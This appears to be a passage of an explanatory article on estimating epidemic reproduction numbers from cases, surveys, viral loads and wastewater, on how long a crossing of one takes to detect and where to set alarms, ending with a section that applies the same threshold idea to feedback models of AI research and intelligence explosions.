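| Wastewater | About four days until an infected person sheds virus, then weeks of shedding | Constant average shedding per infection | Noise, virus from old infections |

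Seriously ill people usually go to hospital whether or not a testing site has opened nearby, but the share of infections that become serious can change quickly. Goldwasser cites global estimates that 3.6% of cases were fatal for the original strain, 2.0% for Delta and 0.7% for Omicron. These are percentages of cases rather than of all infections, so they also depend on testing. As an illustration, suppose the share of infections that are fatal falls from 2.0% to 0.7% over four weeks as Omicron replaces Delta. With a five-day generation interval, the formula for drifting detection gives a factor of 0.83, so if the true R were 1.2, an estimate from deaths would be just below one.

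Random surveys solve the selection problem directly but need many participants. If 1% of the population is infected, a survey of 5,000 people finds about 50 infections, with a standard deviation of 7. Suppose two such surveys, two weeks apart, both find 50. With a five-day generation interval and a constant growth rate, the 95% interval for R runs from 0.87 to 1.15. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* therefore combines statewide surveys in Indiana and Ohio with routinely collected data to estimate R in every American state. This requires assuming that some of what the surveys showed also applies in the other states.

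An antibody survey shows how many people have ever had the disease, so comparing it with cumulative cases gives the average share of infections detected so far. Dividing every case count by that same share leaves R unchanged, so correcting R for changing detection takes at least two surveys. Suppose that in a city of one million, 5% have antibodies in June and 8% in August, with 5,000 cases reported before the June survey and 6,000 between the surveys. Detection was then 10% before June and 20% afterwards. The surveys don't show on which days detection rose, and they would undercount the later infections if antibodies faded.

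### The age of infections

The standard laboratory test for COVID-19 copies viral genetic material in repeated cycles. The more virus a sample contains, the fewer cycles the test needs to detect it. Laboratories usually report only a positive or negative result and discard the number of cycles. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* (Hay, Kennedy-Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) uses the number of cycles to estimate whether infections are growing.

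The amount of virus peaks early in an infection and then declines. In a growing epidemic, a larger share of infected people caught the virus recently, so a random sample contains more high viral loads. Suppose the virus remains detectable for 20 days. If infections grow by 10% a day, 58% of the people with detectable virus caught it in the past week. The figure is 35% if infections are level and 16% if they shrink by 10% a day.

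The method compares people sampled at the same time, so it doesn't matter whether the laboratory tested more people than last week. It requires a random sample and knowledge of how viral loads usually develop. In four Massachusetts care facilities, Hay and colleagues compared estimates from a single round of near-universal testing with those from a model fitted to the percentage infected in three rounds. The estimates agreed on whether infections were growing or shrinking, although the growth rates were quite uncertain. All the rounds took place after the outbreaks had begun, so the researchers could test the method on the early phase only in simulations.

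*Generalizing population RT-qPCR cycle threshold values-informed estimation of epidemiological dynamics* (Lin, Hay and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on simulated epidemics. The accuracy score is the probability that the method estimates a higher R for a random day when the true R is above one than for a random day when it is below one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Simulated situation | Accuracy score |
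|---|---|
| Stable detection | 0.76 |
| Limited number of cases detected per day | 0.74 |
| Detection of severe cases only | 0.64 |
| R close to one for a long time | 0.54 |
| Influenza A | 0.61 |

Viral loads therefore work almost as well when laboratories are at capacity, which is when case counts misleadingly level off. But the method is little better than guessing when R is near one. The relationship between viral loads and R also has to be estimated from case counts in an earlier wave, so that wave needs reliable data.

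### Wastewater

Infected people shed viral material into the sewers whether or not they take a test. *Semiparametric Inference of Effective Reproduction Number Dynamics from Wastewater Pathogen Surveillance Data* (Goldstein, Parker and colleagues, 2023) estimates R from the concentration of that material in wastewater. Its model tracks how many people are newly infected, infectious, or recovered but still shedding, and lets R change weekly. The paper calculates from earlier studies that shedding lasts an average of 23 days after symptoms begin, though most of the material comes from the infectious period.

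In simulations where the agency always detected a fifth of infections, estimates from wastewater were less accurate and less precise than those from cases. People differ greatly in how much virus they shed, and measurements can fluctuate sharply. At the Los Angeles treatment plant in the study, which serves 4.8 million people, the researchers discarded measurements from two days when the concentration was a hundredth or less of its level in neighbouring samples. Wastewater is therefore more useful than cases when detection changes enough to outweigh the extra noise.

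### When the streams disagree

Reported case counts alone can't show whether transmission or detection has changed. For any assumed history of detection rates, an analyst can divide the reports by those rates and calculate a course of R that fits. Reported cases that double every six weeks could mean constant detection and an R of 1.09, or detection that doubles every two weeks and an R of 0.85. Both explanations predict the same reports, so an analyst can't distinguish them with more cases or a better estimator. If a model lets detection vary freely, its estimate of R depends on the prior. Goldstein and colleagues, studying testing volume, also found that case data alone weren't enough to identify changing detection.

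A second data stream helps if its distortions differ from those of the first. Suppose that cases rise by 1.7% a day while the amount of virus in wastewater falls by 3.3% a day. The share of infections detected is then growing by about 5% a day relative to the amount of virus shed per infection. This could mean that testing has improved, or that a new variant makes people shed less. To estimate R from the two streams, the analyst must either assume that detection or shedding has stayed constant or changed slowly, or find a third stream.

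Los Angeles had two such disagreements in 2021. In July, wastewater data gave a stable R of about 2, while all the case-based models showed R declining. The number of COVID-19 patients in hospital peaked in mid-August, earlier than expected if R had still been 2 at the start of the month. Goldstein and colleagues therefore lean towards the case-based estimates.

In October, R was near one when estimated from cases but well below one when estimated from wastewater. Comparing cases with the infections estimated from wastewater suggested that detection had risen sharply, even after adjusting for the number of tests. In simulations, however, the wastewater model estimated the number of infections poorly even when it estimated R well. The researchers also note that hospital numbers showed no sign of growing transmission, but this is weak evidence against the case-based estimates, because an R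 of one would have kept hospital numbers level.

Joint models fit several data streams at once, and their benefit depends on whether they allow detection to change. Suppose cases give an R of 1.09 with a standard error of 0.05, and wastewater gives 0.85 with a standard error of 0.10. A model that treats both as unbiased averages them, with more weight on the cases, and gets 1.04 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.13. If the true R is 0.85, adding the wastewater data has narrowed the interval, but the interval still excludes the true value. A model that allows detection to drift would treat much of the growth in cases as possibly due to a change in testing, so its estimate would be closer to 0.85 and less certain.

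The Orange County model by Bayer and colleagues is one of these more flexible models. It allows R, the fatality rate and the preference for testing infected people to change gradually. It combines weekly tests, cases and deaths from March 2020 to February 2021 with an antibody survey from summer 2020, in which 343 of 2,979 people tested positive. The survey helps determine how many infections the cases and deaths represent.

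EpiEstim and another case-based method gave implausibly high estimates of R for Orange County in spring and early summer 2020, when tests became more widely available. Their estimates also started to rise in midsummer, whereas the joint model's started to rise in October. Bayer and colleagues suspect that large testing sites, which opened in July, caused the earlier rise. They had no independent record of R to confirm this, but in a simulated epidemic with the same numbers of tests, both case-based methods exaggerated the ups and downs of R.

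The joint model also estimated that there were four to eight infections per reported case and that 33% to 62% of residents had been infected by the end of February 2021. With these estimates, the researchers could attribute the end of the winter wave partly to immunity, which they could not have done from R alone. Each fit took about five days to compute, which was fast enough for weekly reports to the county. But the four-week forecasts were poor when transmission changed quickly, and Bayer and colleagues acknowledge that in some weeks the forecasts would have pointed in the wrong direction.

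## How long a crossing of one takes to detect

Even an agency that learned of every infection on the day it happened would need time to notice that R had crossed one. Case numbers vary by chance, so a few extra cases could be the start of a wave or could mean nothing. The wait depends mostly on the number of infections.

### How many infections it takes

Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. Its inverse is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, derive it for R under the renewal equation with Poisson counts:

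Fisher information = summed Λ / R,

where the sum covers the days used for the estimate. The smallest possible standard deviation is therefore √(R / summed Λ). When R is near one, that is 0.2 for a summed Λ of 25, 0.1 for 100 and 0.05 for 400. A better statistical method can't get below this limit unless it brings in other data or stronger assumptions.

To decide whether an epidemic is growing, an agency needs the probability that R is above one. With EpiEstim's default prior (shape 1, rate 0.2), this is the part of the gamma posterior that lies above one:

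The probability that R is above 1 is P(R > 1) = Σ m^j × exp(−m) / j!, where j runs from 0 to the number of cases and m = 0.2 + summed Λ.

The sum is also the probability that a Poisson variable with mean m is no larger than the number of cases, so any spreadsheet can calculate it. Here are the results when cases are 20% above or 20% below Λ:

| Summed Λ | Cases 20% above Λ | P(R > 1) | Cases 20% below Λ | P(R < 1) |
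|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 0.85 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 120 | 0.98 | 80 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 480 | above 0.999 | 320 | above 0.999 |

The same 20% excess is weak evidence that R is above one in a small outbreak, but makes it nearly certain in a large one. A 20% deficit is about as strong as evidence that R is below one. At a summed Λ of 25, the excess is slightly stronger evidence than the deficit, because the prior has a mean of 5 and favours growth.

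The agency has roughly an even chance of estimating a 95% probability that R is above one once summed Λ reaches about 2.7/(R − 1)². The required sum is 68 if R is 1.2, 270 if R is 1.1 and 1,080 if R is 1.05. Halving the difference between R and one quadruples the number of infections required.

Sornette's *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) finds the same relationship in a broader class of models, which researchers also use for earthquakes and financial markets. In these models, some events trigger others and some occur spontaneously. In his simulations, he needs about 2,000 events whose offspring can be observed to have a 50% chance of detecting a reproduction number of 1.05. This is about twice the figure above, mainly because he also has to infer which events were triggered.

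### Rises are slower to detect than falls

Suppose R falls from 1.2 to 0.8 at the peak of a wave, when Λ is 1,000 a day. On the first day, the agency counts about 800 cases instead of 1,200, and the change is obvious. Months later, Λ is down to 10 a day and R rises from 0.8 back to 1.2. The agency now needs about a week of cases to be 95% sure of growth, even if it knows which day to start counting. That is more than two generations, given the first section's mean generation interval of 2.9 days.

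Health authorities usually impose restrictions when case numbers are high, and a new wave usually starts when they are low. A fall in R to below one (control) therefore tends to be easier to detect than a rise to above one (resurgence). Fisher information also falls as R rises, which makes resurgence harder to detect, but this effect is small. Raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 increases the standard deviation of the estimate by 22%, while lowering Λ from 1,000 to 10 makes it ten times larger.

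To measure the difference, Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases. Every infection was recorded immediately, and the generation interval was known. R rose above one and fell below it along smooth curves, and they varied the steepness. They used EpiFilter to calculate each day's probability of growth both in real time (filtered) and in hindsight (smoothed).

They defined the delay as the number of days from when the smoothed probability of growth first passed 0.5 to when the filtered probability did, and did the same for 0.95. For example, if the smoothed probability passed 0.5 on day 100 and the filtered one on day 112, the delay would be 12 days. To compare diseases, they divided each delay by the disease's mean generation time.

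Resurgence took around one mean generation time to detect, at least 5 to 10 times longer than control. The delay appeared to get longer when R rose more steeply. Resurgence also took longer to detect than control in separate simulations of Ebola and COVID-19, in which R changed in steps or with the seasons.

These delays are measured from when the best estimate possible in hindsight crossed one, not from when the true R did. That smoothed estimate can be early or late, so an agency's delay after the actual change could differ. Otherwise the conditions were favourable. The prior gave more weight to values above one, which made the method quicker to signal growth. In the Ebola simulations, there were so few cases that the prior dominated, and the average probability of growth started rising before R did as a result.

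The asymmetry should disappear when case numbers are similar. Parag and Donnelly expect no significant delay in detecting a rise in R if it affects most of the population while cases are high. Control can also take a long time to detect in a small outbreak.

One example is the 2015 outbreak in South Korea of MERS, a respiratory disease that spread mainly in hospitals. Sornette analysed 135 cases by date of symptom onset and estimated in hindsight that people who fell ill between 17 and 27 May infected 3.9 others on average, while those who fell ill from 28 May onwards infected almost nobody. But new cases peaked on 1 June, and an EpiEstim estimate with a seven-day window didn't fall below one until 13 June.

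Most of that gap arises because Sornette estimated the case reproduction number and EpiEstim the instantaneous one. MERS had a mean serial interval of 12.6 days, so people infected by the May patients were still falling ill in June. When Sornette limited his method to the data available at each date, it first showed the collapse with data up to 11 June, just two days before EpiEstim did.

### Growth hidden in an average

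A national estimate can miss growth that is already clear in one region. Parag and Obolski (2023), in *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection*, show that the pooled R is an average of the regional values, weighted by each region's share of total Λ. A region where infections have just begun to rise usually has few of them and therefore little weight.

Suppose that R is 0.8 in a large region and 1.5 in a small one. If everyone infects others after exactly one generation, the numbers develop like this:

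| Generation | Λ, large region | Λ, small region | Pooled R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 720 | 150 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 576 | 225 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 461 | 338 | 1.10 |

The small region's own data would show growth immediately, because 150 cases against a Λ of 100 give a probability above 0.999 that R is above one. The pooled R takes three generations to rise clearly above one, and by then the small region has more than three times as many infections. The agency would also be confident in a pooled estimate of 0.87 that describes neither region, because with a total Λ of 1,000 its standard deviation is only 0.03.

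Growth in one age group or variant can go unnoticed in the same way. Parag and Donnelly mention the Alpha variant of COVID-19, which appeared in Britain when cases were already high, and American adults aged 20 to 49, who sustained resurging epidemics. An agency then faces the usual delay in detecting growth in a small group, and cases among everyone else add noise.

Watching every region separately leads to more false alarms. If R is exactly one in each of 20 regions and the agency raises an alarm when the probability that R has crossed one reaches 95%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one region will trigger an alarm.

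Parag and Obolski propose a compromise, the risk averse reproduction number E, which gives more weight to regions with a higher R:

E = (sum of the squared regional R values) / (sum of the regional R values).

In the example, E is (0.64 + 2.25)/(0.8 + 1.5), or 1.26, so it signals growth from the start. But total infections are still falling then, so E is useful as a warning but not as an estimate of national growth. The paper's abstract also claims that an E below one ensures that local outbreaks are under control. This is too strong, because two regions with R values of 1.1 and 0.5 have an E of 0.91 even though infections are growing in the first.

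### Adding up the delays

An agency also has to wait for people to fall ill and for their cases to be recorded. For COVID-19, the German teams whose estimates Brockhaus and colleagues compared mostly assumed an incubation period of 5.0 to 5.4 days. In the Italian data from the section on nowcasting, 70% of cases were typically in the database eight days after symptom onset, which was enough for a reasonably accurate corrected estimate. A seven-day window then adds about three days. The statistical delay can be taken as one generation, or five days, for resurgence and a fifth to a tenth of that, or half a day to one day, for control.

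| Source of delay | Resurgence, days | Control, days |
|---|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | 5 | 5 |
| Symptoms until 70% of cases are recorded | 8 | 8 |
| Seven-day window | 3 | 3 |
| Telling a change in R from chance | 5 | up to 1 |
| **Total** | **21** | **about 17** |

The last two delays overlap, because Parag and Donnelly's figure already includes EpiFilter's smoothing. Leaving out the window gives 18 days for resurgence and 14 for control, so the true totals are probably between these and the totals that include it. If the agency publishes once a week, the public waits another three days on average.

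Eighteen to 21 days is about four generations of the original COVID-19 strain. By the time the agency can tell that R is above one, infections have doubled if R is 1.2 and grown fivefold if it is 1.5. The times needed to detect resurgence and control also differ much less than in the simulations, because most of the delay is the same for both.

If the agency counts cases by date of report instead, the delay from infection to report replaces the first two rows of the table. Under the German teams' assumptions, this delay averages between 7 days (Ilmenau) and about 12 (Jülich). *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* cites estimated reporting delays of 9 to 12 days for Italy. Adding the window and the statistical delay for resurgence to the German figures gives 15 to 20 days, again with some overlap.

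The smoothing delay depends on the method. In simulated epidemics with abrupt changes in R, Yu and colleagues found that a method with a built-in smoothing assumption took a median of six time steps to detect the change, while their neural network took one. A faster method can reduce this part of the delay, but not the time between infection and illness.

Incomplete counts also lengthen the statistical delay. If the agency knows of only 30% of a day's infections so far, that day contributes 30% of its Λ to the Fisher information. The loss is greater in a growing epidemic, because the most recent days have the least complete counts and the most infections. With the reporting shares from the nowcasting example, the last five days retain 67% of their information if infections grow by 20% a day, and 79% if they shrink by a sixth a day.

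Some agencies don't estimate R at all and simply respond when cases pass a fixed number. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, calculate how much later reported cases reach such a number than infections do. If infections grow at rate k, the agency records a share ρ of them, and each report takes τ days, the delay is

ln(1/ρ)/k + τ.

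With 30% of infections recorded, a ten-day reporting delay and growth of 5% a day, recorded cases cross a threshold 34 days after infections do. Under-reporting accounts for 24 of those days and the reporting delay for the other 10. In a decline at the same rate, the two effects partly cancel, because under-reporting makes cases fall below the threshold 24 days too early while the reporting delay pushes the crossing back by 10 days, leaving it 14 days early. In simulations with COVID-19 parameters, the average difference in timing was more than six times as large during growth as during decline.

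Parag and colleagues conclude that surveillance data support decisions to relax restrictions better than decisions to impose them. But in this example, cases fall below the threshold 14 days before infections do, so an agency that relaxed restrictions then would act too soon. If the agency knows ρ, it can lower the threshold accordingly, which leaves only the ten-day reporting delay in both directions.

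### How published estimates performed

The Italian study by Bizzotto and colleagues offers a partial check on these totals. With 70% of cases reported, its corrected estimate showed four of the five periods of growth after 7 or 8 days, and the other after 17. Those delays leave out incubation, because the study used dates of symptom onset, and the smoothing delay, because the later estimates used for comparison were smoothed in the same way. Adding five days for incubation and three for a seven-day smoothing window gives 15 or 16 days for the four quicker detections and 25 for the slowest.

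This agrees with the table if the statistical delay is close to zero, which makes sense for national case counts in a country as large as Italy. The agreement is partly circular, since the eight-day wait comes from the same data, but the study shows that growth usually became visible as soon as the counts were that complete. With the same additions, the uncorrected estimate with 90% of cases reported took 21 to 38 days. Italy's official estimates, which had a 14-day lag, must have been about as late.

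For Germany, Brockhaus and colleagues didn't measure how many days late each crossing appeared, but the direction of the revisions shows which errors were likely. The epiforecasts and Jülich teams tended to revise their estimates upward while R was rising and downward while it was falling, so their first estimates tended to lag in both directions. The Robert Koch Institute mostly revised its recent estimates upward, which German media pointed out in autumn 2020. An estimate that starts too low shows R rising above one late, but it can also show R falling below one before it has.

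Waiting for estimates to settle wouldn't always have helped. The Robert Koch Institute's estimates stabilised within days, but estimates from epiforecasts and the Swiss Data Science Center for dates 20 days in the past still differed noticeably from their final values.

There doesn't appear to be a comparable public evaluation of the British or CDC estimates. According to Milando and colleagues, the CDC converts the estimated probability that an epidemic is growing into trend categories, rather than presenting R as simply above or below one. It also checks whether hospitals and clinics are reporting as usual. If an outage has made a state's data incomplete, the CDC can withhold that state's estimate until the data are corrected. This avoids reporting a false decline but delays any warning of real growth.

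### Where to set the alarm

An agency that waits for more certainty gets fewer false alarms and detects real growth later. Parag and colleagues use decision theory to find the best point at which to act. The agency should respond once the probability that action is needed reaches a threshold, η. If correct decisions have no cost,

η = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed action).

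If missing a wave is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If missing a wave is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. The customary 95% is right only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed wave, which few people would say about an epidemic.

The next table returns to the small outbreak with a Λ of 10 a day. The second column shows roughly how many days of data it takes to have an even chance of reaching each threshold after R rises to 1.2. The third shows how many false alarms to expect in a year if R stays at exactly one and the agency checks each week's new cases separately:

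| Threshold for P(R > 1) | Days to detect an R of 1.2 | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 4 | 5 |
| 95% | 7 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 14 | 0.5 |

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several warnings in a row. According to *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025), earlier research found that this improves accuracy when the data are noisy. If weekly checks use separate data and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of false alarms in two given consecutive weeks is 0.25%, but confirming real growth takes an extra week. Consecutive daily estimates from a seven-day window share most of their data, so warnings two days in a row are much weaker confirmation.

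The times in the second column assume that the agency starts counting on the day R rises. In reality it doesn't know that day, and a window that starts too early mixes old cases with new ones. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which engineers developed for quality control in factories, avoids this problem. The agency chooses two values of R to distinguish, such as 0.8 and 1.2. Each day it adds the logarithm of how much more probable the day's cases are under the higher value:

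score = cases × ln(1.2/0.8) − (1.2 − 0.8) × Λ.

The agency resets the running total to zero whenever it falls below zero, so a long decline can't build up a negative total that hides the start of growth. With a Λ of 10, a day with 14 cases adds 1.7 and a day with 8 cases subtracts 0.8. The agency raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit.

A limit of 5.9, the natural logarithm of 365, guarantees an average of at least 365 days between false alarms while R is 0.8. If R rises to 1.2, the alarm comes after about a week when Λ is 10, and usually on the first day when Λ is 100. Doubling the guaranteed average time between false alarms delays detection by less than a day when Λ is 10.

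However, the guarantee holds only while R is 0.8 or lower. If R stays at 0.95, the same test gives a false alarm roughly every two months, even though the epidemic is shrinking. Superspreading also makes false alarms more frequent, because the score assumes Poisson counts.

Cases can also rise for reasons other than transmission. Sornette simulated surges of spontaneous events, which correspond to imported infections in an epidemic, to test whether his method would mistake them for self-sustaining growth. The method detected 78% of real episodes of self-sustaining growth and gave false alarms in 2.5% of the surges. When he included a surge as an alternative explanation, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but detection fell to 71%. A competing method, at its most sensitive setting, detected 97% of the real episodes but gave false alarms in 67% of the surges.

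### The case for acting early

Parag and Donnelly argue that authorities should handle resurgence proactively, even if this causes some false alarms. In their simulations, resurgence took about a generation to detect even with perfect data and a method designed to minimise error. Real reporting delays add to this time. They conclude that collecting better and more varied data, such as wastewater samples, is more useful than improving the statistical analysis of case counts. They suggest that conservative policies like those of New Zealand and Australia during the COVID-19 pandemic may have been justified.

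Delays also make it harder to control an epidemic once measures are in place. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* describes simulations of COVID-19 in which an algorithm chose restrictions to keep infections near a target. Reports arrived after 10.5 days on average and covered 30% of infections. Infections overshot the target about fivefold when the algorithm reviewed policy every week and about tenfold when it reviewed policy every two weeks.

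But slow detection alone doesn't justify early action. The threshold η depends only on the costs of the two mistakes, not on how long the evidence takes to arrive. If restrictions cost more than the wave they might prevent, the agency should wait for strong evidence, even if that takes a month. Parag and Donnelly didn't model costs, and they acknowledge that doing so could make the delays acceptable.

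The harm from waiting also depends on R. With a generation interval of five days, a week's delay means 7% more infections if R is 1.05, 29% more if it is 1.2 and 76% more if it is 1.5. An extra week therefore matters least when R is just above one, which is also when growth is hardest to distinguish from chance. Faster growth is more dangerous, but it can be detected from fewer cases.

A government can set a different threshold for each measure. Extra testing in one region does little harm if the alarm is false, so it can be worth starting when the probability of growth is only 20%. Closing schools disrupts thousands of families, and people may stop complying if the government does it repeatedly for waves that never come. The threshold for closures should therefore be higher, and the extra testing can show sooner whether the probability of growth has reached it.

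## Feedback parameters proposed for AI research

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If this makes the next model better at research, that model can contribute more to the one after it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Such an explosion would depend on how strong the feedback is. Researchers have proposed several measures of this strength that, like R, have a threshold at one.

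People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement. According to a note from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

### More researchers against harder ideas

Many of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress. Applied to AI software, it is

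improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is software efficiency, which doubles when the software needs half as much computing power for the same result. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's growth rate halves every time A doubles.

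With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down for any β above zero. This changes if AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then proportional to computing power times software efficiency, L = C × A. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows, A now appears twice in the equation, once because it adds researchers and once because it makes ideas harder to find. Dividing by A gives

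growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

If computing power stays fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is above one.

The ratio λ/β, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This definition also applies when humans do the research, so researchers can try to estimate the ratio from past progress, before AI has automated anything. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys the methods for doing so.

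Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same computers can run two such AIs, after the next doubling four, and so on. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling requires:

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months per doubling | λ/β |
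|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

In all three cases ideas get harder to find. In the first, the number of papers needed triples while the number of AIs only doubles, so progress slows. In the last, the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed, and the doublings come so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

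Forethought uses the letter r for λ/β, while Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the automated version of Jones's equation. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold is the same, but they can otherwise differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Forethought's r is 2 and Ord's is 1.5. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, Forethought's is still 2, but Ord's is 1.1. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 41% in the first case and by only 7% in the second. A λ/β of 2 therefore shows that growth will accelerate, but not how sharply.

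### A reproduction number for AI

The automated Jones equation assumes that AI does all the research and that every improvement immediately makes AI a better researcher. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a more general measure, the recursive reproduction number:

R_AI = χa/σ.

Burtsev measures AI capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. The potential gain, a, is the percentage by which a 1% improvement would raise research productivity if none of the gain were lost. The transmitted share, χ, is the part of this gain that reaches the next generation of systems after losses in testing, training and deployment. The frontier hardness, σ, is the percentage by which the same 1% improvement lowers the productivity of further research because the easier ideas have already been found.

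Suppose that a is 1.5, χ is 0.6 and σ is 1.2. A 1% improvement then adds 0.9% to research productivity through better AI and subtracts 1.2% because new ideas become harder to find, so R_AI is 0.75. If the company gets better at using what its AI produces and χ rises to 0.9, R_AI becomes 1.125, even though the AI is no better. χ can be high with many people involved if they quickly check and adopt AI-generated ideas, and low for a fully autonomous system if most of its results fail evaluation, so it doesn't measure autonomy.

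R_AI is a reproduction number in quite a literal sense, but what reproduces is a lead. Imagine that a laboratory makes a lucky discovery that puts it slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead speeds up its research after a delay τ, the time before an improvement returns as higher research productivity. The lead also fades, because the laboratory has reached the harder problems sooner. If v is the speed of progress, Burtsev's equation for a small lead is

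change in the lead = v × χa × (lead τ ago) − v × σ × (lead now).

Without feedback, a lead would fade at the rate vσ, lasting 1/(vσ) on average. While it lasts, each unit of lead generates new lead at the rate vχa. Multiplying this rate by the average duration gives R_AI = χa/σ, the number of further units of lead that each unit generates before it fades. This corresponds to the number of people someone infects before recovering, if recovery happens at a constant rate. The equation also leads to Wallinga and Lipsitch's formula, R = 1/M(−k), where k is the growth rate of the lead and the generation interval is the delay τ plus an exponentially distributed time with mean 1/(vσ).

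The speed v cancels out of R_AI, so more money, chips or researchers can speed up AI progress without changing R_AI. The delay τ doesn't appear in R_AI either. Like the generation interval during steady epidemic growth, it affects how fast a lead changes, but not whether the lead grows or shrinks.

Burtsev doesn't connect R_AI to Jones's exponents, but the derivation is short. If capability is x = ln A, the growth rate of A is the speed at which x rises, and the automated Jones equation becomes

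speed of x = δ × C^λ × exp(−βx) × exp(λx).

The factor exp(−βx) describes ideas getting harder to find, so the hardness σ is β. The factor exp(λx) describes the additional AI researchers, so the gain a is λ. All of the gain gets through, so χ is 1, and R_AI is λ/β.

R_AI can change as research advances. Burtsev assumes that σ rises steeply as a research approach nears its limits, so R_AI can rise above one for some years and then fall below it again. A new approach with more room for improvement could lift R_AI back above one.

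### Laboratories that learn from each other

AI laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Suppose that two laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.8 from their own work. Each unit of lead in one also generates 0.3 units in the other. If laboratory A starts with a lead of 100 units, the numbers develop like this:

| Generation | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Total |
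|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| 2 | 73 | 48 | 121 |
| 3 | 73 | 60 | 133 |

On its own, either laboratory would see its lead shrink by 20% per generation. Together, they see it grow by 10%.

Burtsev puts these values into a matrix, which can cover any number of laboratories. The entry in row i and column j is the lead that laboratory i gains from each unit of lead in laboratory j. The reproduction number of the whole group is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In this example it is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Epidemiologists use similar matrices for groups that infect each other, such as children and adults.

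The gains have to flow in both directions. If B copied A but A learned nothing from B, the spectral radius would be 0.8, because none of B's gains would return to A. A laboratory that measures only its internal feedback could find a value below one even when the value for the whole industry is above one.

Burtsev compares several such groups in simulations. In an open group, three laboratories that are each below one share their advances freely. In a closed group, the leading laboratory starts at exactly one, but the laboratories share little. The open group takes 2.8 years to get from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for the closed group, even though he assumes 20% less research effort in the open group. These times depend on parameters he chose to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't evidence about real laboratories.

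### Elasticities and a first calibration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop with elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. If 1% more AI capability leads to 0.5% more research effort, the elasticity of research effort to capability is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes.

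The paper asks when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. The condition is

(returns to research) × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1.

The first factor is λ/β. A 1% improvement in software efficiency makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort and so improves efficiency further. If that further improvement is more than 1%, growth accelerates. The product of the factors equals R_AI, calculated from quantities that economists are used to estimating. If AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to A, the last two factors multiply to one, so R_AI equals λ/β.

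To put numbers on the condition, the researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many AI benchmarks. Doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points to this index. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same amount, so one extra point requires about 15% more efficiency. They also take the returns to research to be about one, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the feedback to sustain itself, one extra point of capability must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

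The actual figure appears to be lower. The AI company Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a feedback strength of 0.09/0.15, or a little under 0.6.

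Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only people's work, while AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well. Both problems suggest that the feedback is weaker than 0.6. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have contributed much more per point than the earlier ones. Suppose the first ten points made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the last six raised this to four times. The average would still be 9%, but the last six points would each have added about 20%, which is above the threshold. The survey and the index scores also refer to different models, since the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview.

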